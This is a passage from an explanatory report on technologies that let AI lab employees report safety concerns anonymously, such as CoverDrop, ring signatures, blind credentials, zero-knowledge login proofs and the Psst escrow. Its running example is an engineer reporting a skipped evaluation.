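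Suppose 1% of the lab's 2,000 staff use Tor on the office network in a given week, so the lab's log lists about 20 people. If the lab later learns what is in the report, it will check the log for the eight people who knew about the skipped test. If the engineer used Tor at the office and people's habits are independent, the chance that at least one of the other seven also used it that week is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. In the other 93% of cases, the engineer is the only one of the eight in the log.

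When the engineer uses Tor at home, their internet provider can see that they are using it, but the lab cannot. A Third Opinion question that takes a month may need ten visits, and the engineer has to remember to stay off the office network for each one.

GlobaLeaks also warns that it can't protect someone who submits material that only they owned or had recently viewed. This situation is common at a lab, where access logs cover almost everything.

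### How CoverDrop hides a message

Another approach is to make everybody's phone behave as if its owner were contacting a journalist. Researchers at the University of Cambridge designed CoverDrop to do this and developed it further with the *Guardian*, which first deployed it in its news app in April 2025 as Secure Messaging. The *Guardian* already had SecureDrop, but *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecureDrop was so complicated that reporters had no direct access to it. A small technical team passed messages between sources and reporters, which made replies slow.

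CoverDrop works as follows:

1. When anyone first opens the news app, it creates an encrypted message store of a fixed size and locks it with a random passphrase. Every reader's phone contains this file, so finding it on the engineer's phone proves nothing.

2. A reader who wants to contact a journalist sets up their own store and memorises a passphrase of three words, or five on phones without a suitable security chip.

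3. The app compresses the reader's message and pads it to a fixed length, which typically leaves room for more than 800 characters. It encrypts the result for the chosen journalist and then again for the *Guardian*'s sorting server, called the CoverNode.

4. Every phone keeps a queue of eight outgoing messages, usually all dummies. The real message replaces the first dummy in the queue. Both are the same size, and an observer can't tell them apart.

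5. Each time a reader leaves the app, it waits for a random time, typically about ten minutes on average, and sends the first two messages in the queue. It does this whether or not the reader has written anything.

6. The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption, which shows it which messages are real. It throws away the dummies, shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch of fixed size, with new dummies in any empty places.

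7. Each journalist's app downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message. Only those addressed to that journalist will open.

Replies travel the same route in reverse. Every reader's app downloads all recent replies in encrypted form, and the engineer's phone tries to decrypt them only when the engineer enters the passphrase.

The original design had each phone send a message every hour. This proved impractical because phone operating systems limit what apps can do in the background. Tying the messages to ordinary use of the app solved the problem, but a phone whose owner never opens the app provides no cover for anyone.

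The CoverNode also waits for many messages to arrive before it publishes anything. In the designers' illustrative figures, it publishes a batch of 500 messages once 500,000 have arrived, or after an hour if at least 100,000 have. Somebody who has watched the engineer's phone send a message can't tell whether any of those 500 came from that phone.

### What CoverDrop protects against, and what it costs

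Hugenroth and colleagues assume a powerful opponent who wants to know whether a particular person has contacted a journalist. Their example is an organisation that wants to retaliate after someone exposes its wrongdoing. This opponent can watch all the person's internet traffic, read everything on the *Guardian*'s rented cloud services, and seize the *Guardian*'s own servers once they are switched off.

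The opponent can also confiscate the phone. University of Cambridge researchers designed the start screen to look the same whether or not the owner has ever used the feature. The designers estimate that guessing a three-word passphrase would take about 14,000 years, because the phone's security chip makes each attempt take a second. But the owner must notice that the phone is missing and reset it afterwards, because someone who secretly copied the message store twice could see that its contents had changed.

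The designers also promise only limited protection against spyware that records the screen, and they assume that the news organisation is honest. CoverDrop keeps the source anonymous to the journalist at first. But the reporters the designers interviewed said that a source rarely stays completely anonymous as an investigation goes on, because somebody has to check that the source works where they claim to.

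Partly for this reason, the *Guardian* asks for the details that Third Opinion tells people to omit. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips*, quotes the newspaper's advice that "specifics are critical, such as names, locations and dates". Asking for specifics makes sense when a journalist will protect the source and decide what to print. But if the article repeats them, the engineer's manager can read them too.

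CoverDrop needs little bandwidth. For an app with 30 million installations and up to five million daily users, Hugenroth and colleagues estimate that the server would receive up to 850,000 messages an hour, of which 50 to 100 would be real. Each reader would download at most 500 kilobytes a day, about as much as one illustrated news story. The *Guardian*'s app had one million daily users in September 2025. If each opened it twice a day, as the designers assume, the server would receive about 170,000 messages an hour.

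Delay affects users more than bandwidth use does. A message can take up to an hour to arrive, so journalists usually move to Signal or a phone call once they and the source trust each other. CoverDrop also can't carry documents. The *Guardian* has to maintain its own servers in secured rooms, with a separate internet connection, and replace its main encryption key every year.

Tobitt reports that the *Guardian* considers the tips "orders of magnitude better" than those from its other channels and has published front-page stories based on them. The newspaper gave no figures, and it withheld examples because they could help someone identify a source. No other newsroom was believed to have adopted the system by March 2026, although the code is free to use.

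Luke Hoyland, who leads the *Guardian*'s investigations and reporting developers, thinks that many people in the United States may be downloading the newspaper's app specifically to contact its journalists. This is somewhat worrying for sources, because CoverDrop hides which of the app's users sent a message but not who installed the app the week before a story appeared.

CoverDrop's audit was thorough but didn't cover everything that sources now use. According to 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report*, six auditors spent 44 working days on the system in January and February 2024. 7ASecurity's summary of the findings (2024) lists seven medium-severity vulnerabilities, all since fixed, and 26 lesser weaknesses. One of the seven let anyone holding an unlocked Android phone reopen the messages without the passphrase. The auditors tested reference apps that other newspapers can adapt, not the *Guardian*'s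 own. They also couldn't test the app that journalists use, because it was still in development.

The same summary describes the CoverNode as running inside a protected area of the processor that would shield its keys even from someone with access to the machine. Hugenroth and colleagues still listed this as a plan in June 2025. A source has no way to find out which is true today. However, the *Guardian* can print a fingerprint of its main encryption key in the newspaper, so a source could compare it with the key in the app and detect a substitution.

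### Would CoverDrop work for lab staff?

If all 2,000 people at the invented lab had an app like this, with a regulator at the other end instead of a newspaper, every phone would send the same kind of traffic and nobody would stand out in the network logs. All eight people who knew about the skipped test would appear in those logs, whereas a log of Tor use would probably show only the engineer. The app's messages are short, but the engineer needs only a few sentences to name the model and point out that two sets of results are identical. The regulator can then request the launch review from the lab.

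Having fewer users would make the system slower. If all 2,000 opened the app twice a day, they would send 8,000 messages a day, and the server would need twelve and a half days to collect the 100,000-message minimum in CoverDrop's design. A lab's version could instead publish one batch a day. A question from the regulator and the engineer's answer would then take about two days, which is fast enough for most investigations but too slow to stop a launch planned for the next day.

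Persuading people to open the app would be harder. Readers open the *Guardian*'s app for the news, which produces the cover traffic. Few people would open an app that only sent safety reports, so anyone who did would stand out. The lab could add the feature to an app staff use every day, such as one for canteen menus or room bookings.

It could also use laptops, which don't restrict background programs as phones do. If each of the 2,000 laptops sent one message an hour, the cover traffic wouldn't depend on anyone's habits. But the lab manages those laptops, and its software may be able to record what the engineer types or capture the screen before the app encrypts anything. CoverDrop's designers don't promise strong protection on a phone with spyware, and much the same limit can apply to a device that an employer controls.

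The app should therefore go on personal phones, where the lab can't require it. If 30% of staff installed it, about two of the engineer's seven colleagues who knew about the test would have it. This is much better than using Tor on the office network, but a manager who saw the app on the engineer's phone could rule out most of the other suspects.

The lab must not run the server either. The CoverNode can distinguish real messages from dummies, so an operator that also saw which phone each message came from could identify the senders. At the *Guardian*, rented cloud services receive the connections from phones but can't decrypt the messages. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that future versions could pass messages through servers run by several news organisations, so sources would not have to trust any single organisation. For AI labs, a regulator and a nonprofit such as AIWI could each run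 a server.

A regulator that received a report through such an app would not know whether it came from someone at the lab, which is also true of the AI Office today. The *Guardian*'s journalists deal with this by asking sources to prove who they are, but sources who do so are no longer anonymous to them.

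## Proving employment at a lab without giving a name

A membership proof is evidence that someone belongs to a group, such as a lab's staff, without showing which member they are. A source could use one to convince a journalist or a regulator that they work at the lab while staying anonymous to them. Without such proof, a regulator that receives an engineer's anonymous report about a skipped evaluation can't rule out that a prankster or a competitor sent it.

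The usual substitute is a trusted person who checks names and keeps them secret. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter backing Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the letter said that signatures were verified and that signers could remain anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. Readers have to trust the organisers that the anonymous signers are real, and a court could demand any list of names the organisers kept.

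Several cryptographic methods can replace the trusted person. They differ mainly in who has to cooperate and who can see that an employee has obtained a proof.

### Ring signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the engineer signed the report this way, the regulator would know that it came from someone at the lab, but also who wrote it.

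In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Rivest, Shamir and Tauman imagined a cabinet member who wants to leak a story about the prime minister and convince a journalist that it came from the cabinet. Their solution is a ring signature, which lists every member of the cabinet and shows that one of them signed, without revealing to anyone which one.

The method treats each public key as a way of scrambling a number. Anyone can scramble, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble. For a ring of three people, the signature has to satisfy this equation:

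E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v

Here v is a random starting value, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are scrambled versions of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, one for each person. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and E is an encryption whose key comes from the text of the report. The calculation starts from v and has to end at v, which is why the signature is called a ring. If the engineer is the second person, they sign as follows:

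1. They compute the key for E from the report and pick v at random.
2. They pick x₁ and x₃ at random and scramble them with their colleagues' public keys to get y₁ and y₃.
3. They work out the only value of y₂ that closes the ring.
4. They unscramble y₂ with their own private key to get x₂.
5. They send the report with the three public keys, v, x₁, x₂ and x₃.

The regulator scrambles the three numbers again and confirms that the ring closes. An outsider could complete the first three steps but not the fourth. In the finished signature, x₂ looks as random as x₁ and x₃, so it doesn't help identify the signer. Changing one word of the report changes the key for E, so the ring no longer closes.

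Rivest and colleagues show that even an opponent with unlimited computing power can only guess who signed, with a one in r chance of being right in a ring of r people. Seizing the engineer's private key later wouldn't help. The engineer can still prove authorship, for instance to claim protection under EU law, if they keep a record of how they generated the random numbers.

An older method, the group signature, has a manager who hands out the keys and can unmask any signer. A ring signature has no manager, and the engineer can list people in the ring without their permission. This makes it the only one of these methods that works without help from the lab, Google or any other company. But everyone in the ring must already have a public key, and the regulator has to know that the keys belong to the lab's staff. Many software engineers publish keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the lab's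 recruiters and lawyers probably don't. A ring signature also attaches people's names to an accusation they have never read.

A ring signature gets longer with each person added to the ring. With common 2,048-bit keys, a signature for a ring of 2,000 people would take up about one megabyte, which is easy to upload to GlobaLeaks but far too large for CoverDrop's short messages.

A ring of 500 people chosen at random would not hide the engineer well. The manager knows that only eight people could have written the report, and the ring would include, on average, fewer than two of the other seven. That would leave about 2.7 suspects instead of eight. The ring has to include all seven of those colleagues, and the simplest way to ensure that is to list everyone at the company who has a key.

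### Credentials that the lab signs without seeing them

A lab that wants to help can issue every employee an anonymous credential using a blind signature, a technique that the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. The technique is usually compared to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. An employee seals a slip of paper inside, the lab signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip, which the lab never reads.

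The mathematics works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the lab publishes n = 55 and e = 3, and keeps d = 27 secret. The lab signs a number by raising it to the power 27 and taking the remainder after dividing by 55. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 55 again, which gives back the original number.

1. The engineer picks a serial number, 8, and a blinding factor, 2, and keeps both secret.
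2. The engineer calculates 8 × 2³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9, and sends 9 to the lab from their work account.
3. The lab confirms that the engineer works there, signs 9 and returns 4, the remainder of 9²⁷.
4. The engineer divides 4 by the blinding factor and gets 2.
5. Months later, the engineer sends a regulator the serial number 8 and the signature 2. The regulator calculates 2³ = 8 and knows that the lab signed this serial number for somebody.

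Dividing by 2 works because signing undoes cubing. The lab's signature on 8 × 2³ is its signature on 8, multiplied by 2.

The lab has seen only 9 and 4. If the regulator shows the lab serial number 8, the lab can't look up who requested it, because 9 fits other serial numbers equally well. For example, an employee with serial number 7 and blinding factor 8 would also have sent 9, since 7 × 8³ = 3,584 leaves the same remainder.

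A real system uses values of n with more than 600 digits. It also signs a scrambled version of the serial number, called a hash, instead of the number itself. Otherwise anyone could pick a signature such as 3, cube it and claim to hold a credential with the serial number 27.

Systems of this general kind are already widely used. *Anonymous credentials*, a primer by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes one called Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare and Apple use.

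Although the lab can't trace a credential, it knows who asked for one. If only three employees ask, the lab has three suspects when a report arrives. It should therefore issue credentials to everyone, for example when they join. Employees should do the blinding on their own phones, because a work laptop could record the serial number.

A dishonest lab could also sign each person's credential with a different key and later see which key fits the report. Staff can prevent this by checking that they all have the same public key. It is harder to stop a lab from signing extra credentials for itself and using them to send the regulator false reports that seem to come from employees.

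### Zero-knowledge proofs from a company login

StealthNote is a message board where people can post anonymously as members of their company. It relies on the Google accounts that many employers already give their staff, so the company doesn't have to issue anything new.

When someone clicks "Sign in with Google", Google sends back a token, a short, digitally signed text. The token contains the person's name and e-mail address, the company's domain (the part of the address after the @), the app they are signing in to, and when Google issued the token and when it expires. It also contains a "nonce", a value the app can choose. mempirate (2025), a pseudonymous developer, explains that StealthNote puts the public half of a short-lived signing key in the nonce. The token therefore ties the key to an employee's account.

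The browser creates a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. Showing the whole token would also prove where the engineer works, but it would reveal their name.

A well-known illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. A colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether the friend swapped them. Someone who couldn't see a difference would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

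A StealthNote proof shows that the user has a token signed by Google, that the email address in it ends with the company's domain, and that its nonce contains a particular key. Lisa A. (2025) explains in *StealthNote* that the user's browser produces the proof, so the name and address never leave the device. The server checks the proof and confirms that the signature is Google's. Readers see the message and the domain, and can also check the proof. Fischietto's *How It Works* describes a similar prototype for whistleblowers, in which the server's operator could delete a report but couldn't alter it without invalidating the proof.

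These proofs are short. *Nozee* (Guo and Chung, 2023) measured an earlier system of the same type. Creating a proof on a MacBook Air took about 47 seconds and nearly five gigabytes of memory, but the proof was 805 bytes long and took 0.28 seconds to check. Its length doesn't depend on how many people work at the company.

However, the proof hides an employee's name only from readers, and the login still leaves a record. Google knows which account signed in to StealthNote, and the lab can probably find out too. Google's *OAuth log events*, a help page for companies that use its accounts, describes a log that shows administrators who authorised an outside app, the app's name, the date and the network address. Some security teams will get an automatic warning. detection.fyi's *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* is a ready-made rule that raises an alert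 the first time anyone at a company signs in to a new app, even if the app asks only for basic identity information. The rule is meant to catch hackers who trick staff into authorising malicious apps, but it would also flag the first employee to try StealthNote.

Guo and Chung acknowledge that the anonymity set in such a system is everyone at the organisation who has used the same login, which may be far smaller than the whole staff. If one in twenty employees had signed in to StealthNote, there would be a 70% chance that none of the engineer's seven knowledgeable colleagues had, in which case the log would single out the engineer, much as an office Tor log can.

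A login that everyone uses would protect the engineer better. Nozee took its token from a ChatGPT login, which wouldn't stand out at most companies. Such a login would be much less useful to OpenAI's own staff, because their employer runs the service. Nozee also depended on a detail of how ChatGPT's website worked in 2023. Guo and Chung found no other site whose tokens suited their purpose, and OpenAI could have changed its tokens at any time.

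The nonce can also expose the reporter. Fischietto fills it with a hash of the report and sends it to Google during the login. If the report later becomes public and Google has kept the nonce, Google could hash the text and look up the account that sent the same value, and a court could order it to. mempirate describes a fix that zkLogin, a system for blockchain accounts, already uses. The user's device mixes a secret random value into the nonce, so Google can't connect it to anything published later. Any version for whistleblowers should do the same.

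### The Harvard prototypes

In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers, on three other ways to prove employment. All three use traces that an employee's ordinary activity leaves, so the employer doesn't need to agree. Nora Trapp, an engineer on the project, describes them as prototypes that newsrooms and advocacy groups can adapt, and the team has published the code.

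**A signed work e-mail.** Company mail servers usually sign outgoing messages digitally so that other servers can detect forgeries. The Harvard tool generates a random grocery list, which the engineer sends from their work address to their personal one. The engineer then uploads the e-mail, and the tool checks the signature and the list before issuing a credential. The tool requires a new message because anyone who has received an e-mail from the lab already has an old one.

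To the lab, this looks like someone sending themselves a shopping list. But the message stays in the lab's archive, and because the code is public, a security team could learn to recognize such lists and search for them. Trapp mentions that other kinds of message could work too, and a tool that varied them would be harder to detect.

The mail server's signature also covers the sender's address, so the verification server receives the engineer's name when it checks the e-mail. The engineer is not anonymous to that server, even if the credential omits their name. A blind signature would prevent the server from linking the credential to the engineer when it later arrives with a report, but the server could still identify who had requested one. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the requester's identity too, and Nozee's developers built on an existing project that makes such proofs about e-mails.

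An engineer can prove employment with a **notarised web session**. LinkedIn and GitHub let users verify a work e-mail address. A browser extension uses TLSNotary, an open-source tool, to prove that one of these sites has confirmed an address at the lab, without revealing the engineer's name or full e-mail address. The engineer can do this from home without the lab seeing it. Former employees can also use this method if they verified the address before they left.

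Trapp writes that the process happens entirely on the user's device, but mempirate argues that such proofs always need a third party. A website and a browser encrypt their connection with shared keys, so a user acting alone could forge the record of what the site sent. This argument is convincing, so the regulator has to trust whoever runs the notary not to help an impostor. A LinkedIn profile may also show that its owner has verified their workplace, which would let the manager rule out colleagues who haven't.

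**The company's network address.** Large organisations often own recognisable blocks of internet addresses, so when the engineer connects from the office, Psst's server can identify the connection as coming from the lab. A technique called domain fronting hides the destination from the lab. The browser appears to contact a large, harmless website, but the encrypted request instructs the delivery network behind that site to forward it to Psst. Psst's server then returns a signed statement to the effect that "This anonymous user was recently seen inside Corporation X's network".

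Trapp acknowledges that small organisations often have no network addresses of their own and that people other than employees may use a company's network. She considers the method good enough for big technology companies, universities and government agencies, partly because lawyers or journalists will read the reports later and can filter out impostors. The engineer should use a personal phone, because some companies configure work laptops so that they can read encrypted traffic. Finding a delivery network that allows domain fronting may also be difficult, since Google and Amazon stopped allowing it on their services in 2018.

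### One-time tags

With the original kind of ring signature, nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same person. This protects the signer, but it also lets one employee send eight reports and pass for eight people. It makes following up harder for honest reporters too, because a regulator can't tell whether a second message comes from the same reporter or from a colleague who has heard about the case.

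A one-time tag solves both problems. The engineer's device calculates it from a secret that belongs to their membership and a label that the regulator chooses, such as "reports about this lab, 2026":

tag = H(secret, label)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The membership proof also shows that the engineer calculated the tag correctly. If the engineer reports again under the same label, the tag is the same, so the regulator knows to count one person, but under another label the tag is different and nobody can connect the two. Cryptographers call a ring signature with such a tag a linkable ring signature.

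For a blind credential, the serial number can serve as the tag. If another message arrives with the number 8, the regulator knows the same person sent it. The lab must give each employee only one credential per period, or someone could collect several and pose as different people.

Tags would also be useful for open letters. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories to a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. On 28 July 2026, the list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. One-time tags would let readers check for themselves that those 267 were different people.

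The secret in the formula has to be hard to guess. An employee's e-mail address wouldn't work, even though everybody has exactly one, because the lab knows all 2,000 addresses and could calculate every possible tag in less than a second. Nothing else in a Google token would work either, because Google knows everything in it. One option is a separate server that gives each user a permanent random secret without learning who they are, though this adds another operator to the system.

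If the label covers a whole year, the regulator can connect the report about the skipped test with an unrelated complaint that the engineer sends in June, which could identify the engineer if only one person knew about both. If the label changes every month, one employee can count as twelve people by December. An escrow that opens reports only after several people have complained needs a label that lasts at least as long as the escrow holds the first report.

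To resume a conversation, the engineer can use the public half of a new signing key as the serial number. They sign every later message with the private half, which proves to the regulator that it comes from the same employee without revealing who they are. This is safer than a mailbox password in one respect, because whoever runs the mailbox could reset a password and impersonate the engineer. But anyone who finds the private key on the engineer's phone can connect them to the report.

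### How much a proof of employment helps

The methods leave different traces:

| Method | What the recipient learns | What the lab may see | Works for former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | One of the listed people signed | Nothing | Only if the recipient accepts their key |
| Blind-signed credential | The lab issued the sender a credential | Who received a credential | Until the lab's key expires |
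| StealthNote | The sender has an account at the lab | Who signed in and when | No |
| Signed work e-mail | The sender could send mail from the lab | A shopping list in its mail archive | Only with a credential from before they left |
| Notarised web session | Another site confirmed the sender's work address | Nothing | Yes, if they verified it before leaving |
| Network address | The sender was recently on the lab's network | A visit to an unrelated website | Only with a statement from before they left |

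The engineer gives up almost no anonymity by proving that they work at the 2,000-person company, provided that the lab can't see them obtain the proof. The report already reads as if an insider wrote it, and its facts already narrow down who could have written it to eight people. With the proof, the regulator can rule out most pranksters and competitors.

Proof that the engineer belongs to the six-person evaluation team would be more persuasive than proof of employment alone, because the team's members are best placed to know whether the test took place. A ring signature makes this easy, since the engineer can list just those six names. A lab could also issue separate credentials to each team. But anyone who sees the proof would then have at most six suspects, even if the report itself is vague. A recipient should therefore accept proof of employment at the company and never ask for anything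 narrower.

None of these methods can show that a report is true. The engineer could have misread the launch review or hold a grudge against the manager. A salesperson who had only heard a rumour about the test, or a thief who had broken into an employee's account, could get the same credential. The methods also exclude some honest people, such as a contractor who helped with the evaluation but never had a company e-mail address.

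The value of proof of employment depends on what the recipient can do next. The AI Office can ask the lab for its test records, which would confirm or refute the report regardless of who sent it. It would therefore use the proof mainly to decide which reports to read first. A journalist can't compel the lab to produce anything, and may have little besides the source's position to justify weeks of work.

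No AI lab appears to have adopted any of these methods for safety reports. The OpenAI and Anthropic hotlines accept anonymous reports without requiring cryptographic proof of employment, and the AI Office's tool doesn't seem to require it either. Only the blind-signature scheme would need labs to take part. A regulator or a nonprofit could accept notarised LinkedIn sessions without a lab's permission, and the lab wouldn't see which of its staff had used them.

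## Holding reports until others match: the Psst safe

A source who can prove that they work at a lab may still not want to report alone. If the engineer is the only one to report the skipped test, the manager has one person to look for, and the report has only one person's word to support it. A second reporter would take less risk, so each of the eight people who know may wait for someone else to report first, in which case nobody does.

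Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, described this to TIME as the "first mover problem". CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025) gives an example from her earlier work. Three people at Meta each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Two were working with different journalists and one with a civil society group, and the story never came out.

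An information escrow keeps a report sealed until a stated condition is met, usually the arrival of a second report about the same thing, so that the first accuser is not exposed alone. Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019), in *Cryptography for #MeToo*, compare it to sealed envelopes, each with the name of the accused on the outside and the name of the accuser inside. A trusted person sorts the envelopes into piles by the name on the outside and opens a pile only when it contains three.

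A match doesn't make the engineer harder to find, though. If two of the eight have reported, a manager who picks a name at random will pick a reporter one time in four instead of one in eight. But two people who agree are harder to dismiss as one employee with a grudge. Their joint account can also combine facts that neither knew alone, which may mislead a manager who is looking for a single author. Gibson told TIME that when a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed the company's work for oil companies, Microsoft couldn't immediately tell who had supplied the information.

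### Making a deposit

Gibson founded Psst with Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras in September 2024. Its escrow, the Psst Safe, opened on 20 January 2025 and mainly serves people in the tech industry and the US government. For the engineer, a deposit would go roughly as follows:

1. The website asks whether they are using a work device or network, and explains how to clear the browser's records and move to a personal device.

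2. They choose between an immediate consultation with one of Psst's lawyers and contact only if someone else deposits a similar concern.

3. They pick their employer and the subject of their concern from drop-down lists.

4. They describe the concern in writing. AIWI's *Psst.org* tells people not to include documents or other attachments in this first message.

5. They leave a way for the lawyers to reach them, such as a Proton e-mail address opened under a false name.

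6. Their browser encrypts the text and the contact details before sending them. It leaves the company and the area of work readable so that Psst can look for matches.

If two deposits match and both depositors have asked for advice when that happens, Psst's lawyers decrypt the deposits and contact each person separately. Psst promises a "firewall" between them so that neither learns who the other is. They can walk away or later decide to act as a group.

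Leaving out attachments removes the risk that a file reveals its author. The lawyers then start with an unsupported story, but they can ask for evidence later. The contact details matter more for anonymity. If the engineer gives a phone number registered in their own name, the lawyers can identify them, and the deposit is confidential rather than anonymous.

### Who could open a sealed deposit

Psst's legal team holds the only decryption key, so a deposit stays sealed only if the lawyers keep their promise not to open it before a match. The engineer has more reason to trust them than to trust a hotline vendor, because the lawyers work for whistleblowers, not the lab. But the engineer can't check whether anyone has opened the deposit.

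A hacker who copied the database would see unreadable text next to a company name and an area of work. At a large company, thousands of people could match both fields, but at the engineer's lab only six people work on biosecurity evaluation. A cautious depositor should therefore pick the broadest area that fits.

A hacker who took over the website could do more harm, because the site supplies the code that encrypts each deposit and the hacker could change it to copy the text before encrypting it. For this reason, TIME considers the safe marginally more vulnerable than an app such as Signal. The Psst site also warns that end-to-end encryption needs JavaScript, which Tor Browser turns off at its highest security setting, so someone who chooses that setting for extra protection could lose the encryption in their browser.

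The main defence against a court is legal privilege, which generally prevents it from forcing a lawyer to reveal what a client said when seeking legal advice. Psst says it will fight any attempt to make it hand over deposits. However, TIME points out that an opponent could sue to obtain the key, and that privilege only restrains people who respect the law. Psst asks for contact details partly to ensure privilege applies when its lawyers get in touch, which suggests that a deposit without contact details would have weaker protection.

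### How many people have used it

Gibson gave the only published figures in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. She said Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, and 55 employees made deposits in the safe. She hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year, but Psst does not appear to have published newer figures.

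Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately, and the vast majority of new clients wanted to remain anonymous. Gibson said the safe had produced at least one match, though she could not give details, and that Psst needed to make the matching feature better known. The figures cover every tech company and government agency, and Psst hasn't said how many deposits came from AI labs.

Psst has shown that insiders will use a lawyer-run website, but one known match is too little evidence to judge the escrow. If fewer than half of the 55 chose to wait for a match, at most 27 deposits were waiting, probably spread over many employers.

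### The Rendezvous Protocol

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which built the prototypes for proving employment, also designed the Rendezvous Protocol, which finds matches without giving anyone early access to the reports. The lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* defines a match as two reports with the same company name and the same issue tag, such as "fraud" or "AI safety".

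The engineer's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, for example Psst's legal team, can read it. It then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends each one to a server run by a different organisation. The engineer also attaches a proof of employment and the tags. When enough matching reports have arrived, each server independently sends its fragments to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts the reports.

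Two numbers control this process. The matching threshold is the number of reports that must arrive, which Trapp says the recipient can set at two, three or more. The server quorum is the number of servers whose fragments the recipient needs to rebuild any one report. With a matching threshold of three and a server quorum of two, three people have to report, and two servers have to confirm that they did.

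The splitting relies on secret sharing, a technique published in 1979 by Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the ring signature. The simplest version uses a straight line, which can be determined from two points but not from one. The following example has three servers and a server quorum of two. All calculations are modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 is kept.

Suppose the secret is 7. A real report is far longer, but a computer can treat it, or the key that unlocks it, as a large number. The engineer's device picks a random slope, 4, and calculates a share for each server:

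f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 11)

- Server 1 receives f(1) = 11, which leaves a remainder of 0.
- Server 2 receives f(2) = 15, which leaves 4.
- Server 3 receives f(3) = 19, which leaves 8.

The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which no server receives. If servers 1 and 2 send their shares to the recipient, the recipient sees that the line rises by 4 from x = 1 to x = 2. Server 1's share is 0, so the value at x = 0 is 0 − 4 = −4, which is the same as 7 modulo 11. Any other pair of servers gives the same answer, so the recipient can still rebuild the report if one server breaks down or its operator refuses to cooperate.

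Server 2's share of 4 reveals nothing about the secret on its own. A secret of 0 with a slope of 2 would produce that share, and so would a secret of 1 with a slope of 7. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits the share with exactly one slope, and the device picked the slope at random.

A dishonest server could also send a false share. If server 3 sent 5 instead of 8, the shares from servers 1 and 2 would still give a secret of 7, but those from servers 1 and 3 would give 3, and those from servers 2 and 3 would give 2. The recipient would know that a share was false but not which server had sent it. Trapp says the Rendezvous Protocol includes cryptographic checks that identify the dishonest server, so the recipient can ban it.

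If the operators of two of the three servers colluded, they could reassemble a report before it matched any other, but it would still be encrypted, and they would need the recipient's private key to read it. Psst therefore shouldn't run more than one of the servers, because with two servers and its own key it could open any report, as its lawyers can today.

Trapp writes that outsiders can't tell whether one person or many have reported the same issue. But the servers have to sort reports by company and issue, so whoever runs a server can presumably count them. A count of one under "AI safety" at the engineer's lab could start a search for the person who filed the report, even though the count wouldn't identify them.

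### Secure hardware and the trust it needs

The Harvard team also explored running the matching program in a trusted execution environment, a closed-off part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The program could then compare complete reports without revealing them to Psst's staff.

The reporter can use remote attestation to check which program is running there, which visitors to Third Opinion cannot do. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The reporter's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. If Psst had added a line that copied every deposit, the fingerprints would differ and the device could refuse to send the report.

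The signatories of the 2024 open letter asked for verifiable anonymity. Remote attestation comes closer to this than a written promise does, but it moves some of the trust to the chip's manufacturer. Trapp acknowledges that some manufacturers have a history of security flaws. She suggests combining chips from several manufacturers with the Rendezvous Protocol, so that one flaw would not expose everything.

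The engineer also needs trustworthy software to compare the fingerprints. If a page from Psst's own website did this, a hacker who controlled the site could make it show a match every time. A separate app from another organisation would be safer.

None of this appears to be in use yet. Psst planned a second version of the safe for early 2025, with better authentication and a language model to find patterns, according to its funding appeal, *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action*. In August 2025, Psst's staff were still doing the matching themselves, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). In June 2026, Psst's *About US* advertised a three-month contract for an engineer to build the next version, which would use secure hardware and be based partly on the Harvard prototypes.

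| | Psst Safe in use | Harvard prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds matches | Psst's staff | Several independent servers |
| What has to match | Company and area of work | Company and issue tag |
| Who could open a report early | Psst's lawyers | The recipient, with a quorum of servers |
| How the recipient knows the reporter is an insider | The lawyers vet the story | A proof of employment |
| What the reporter can verify | That they left no real name or address | Also the matching program, if it runs in secure hardware |

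### Callisto and WhoToo

Gibson told GIJN that Psst loosely modelled its safe on Callisto, an escrow for reports of sexual assault at American universities. A student could ask Callisto to release a report only if somebody else named the same person. Arun, Kate and colleagues report in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* that 13 universities with a total of more than 100,000 students had used it. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. People who look for such a site may already be more willing to report, so the escrow probably wasn't the only cause of these differences.

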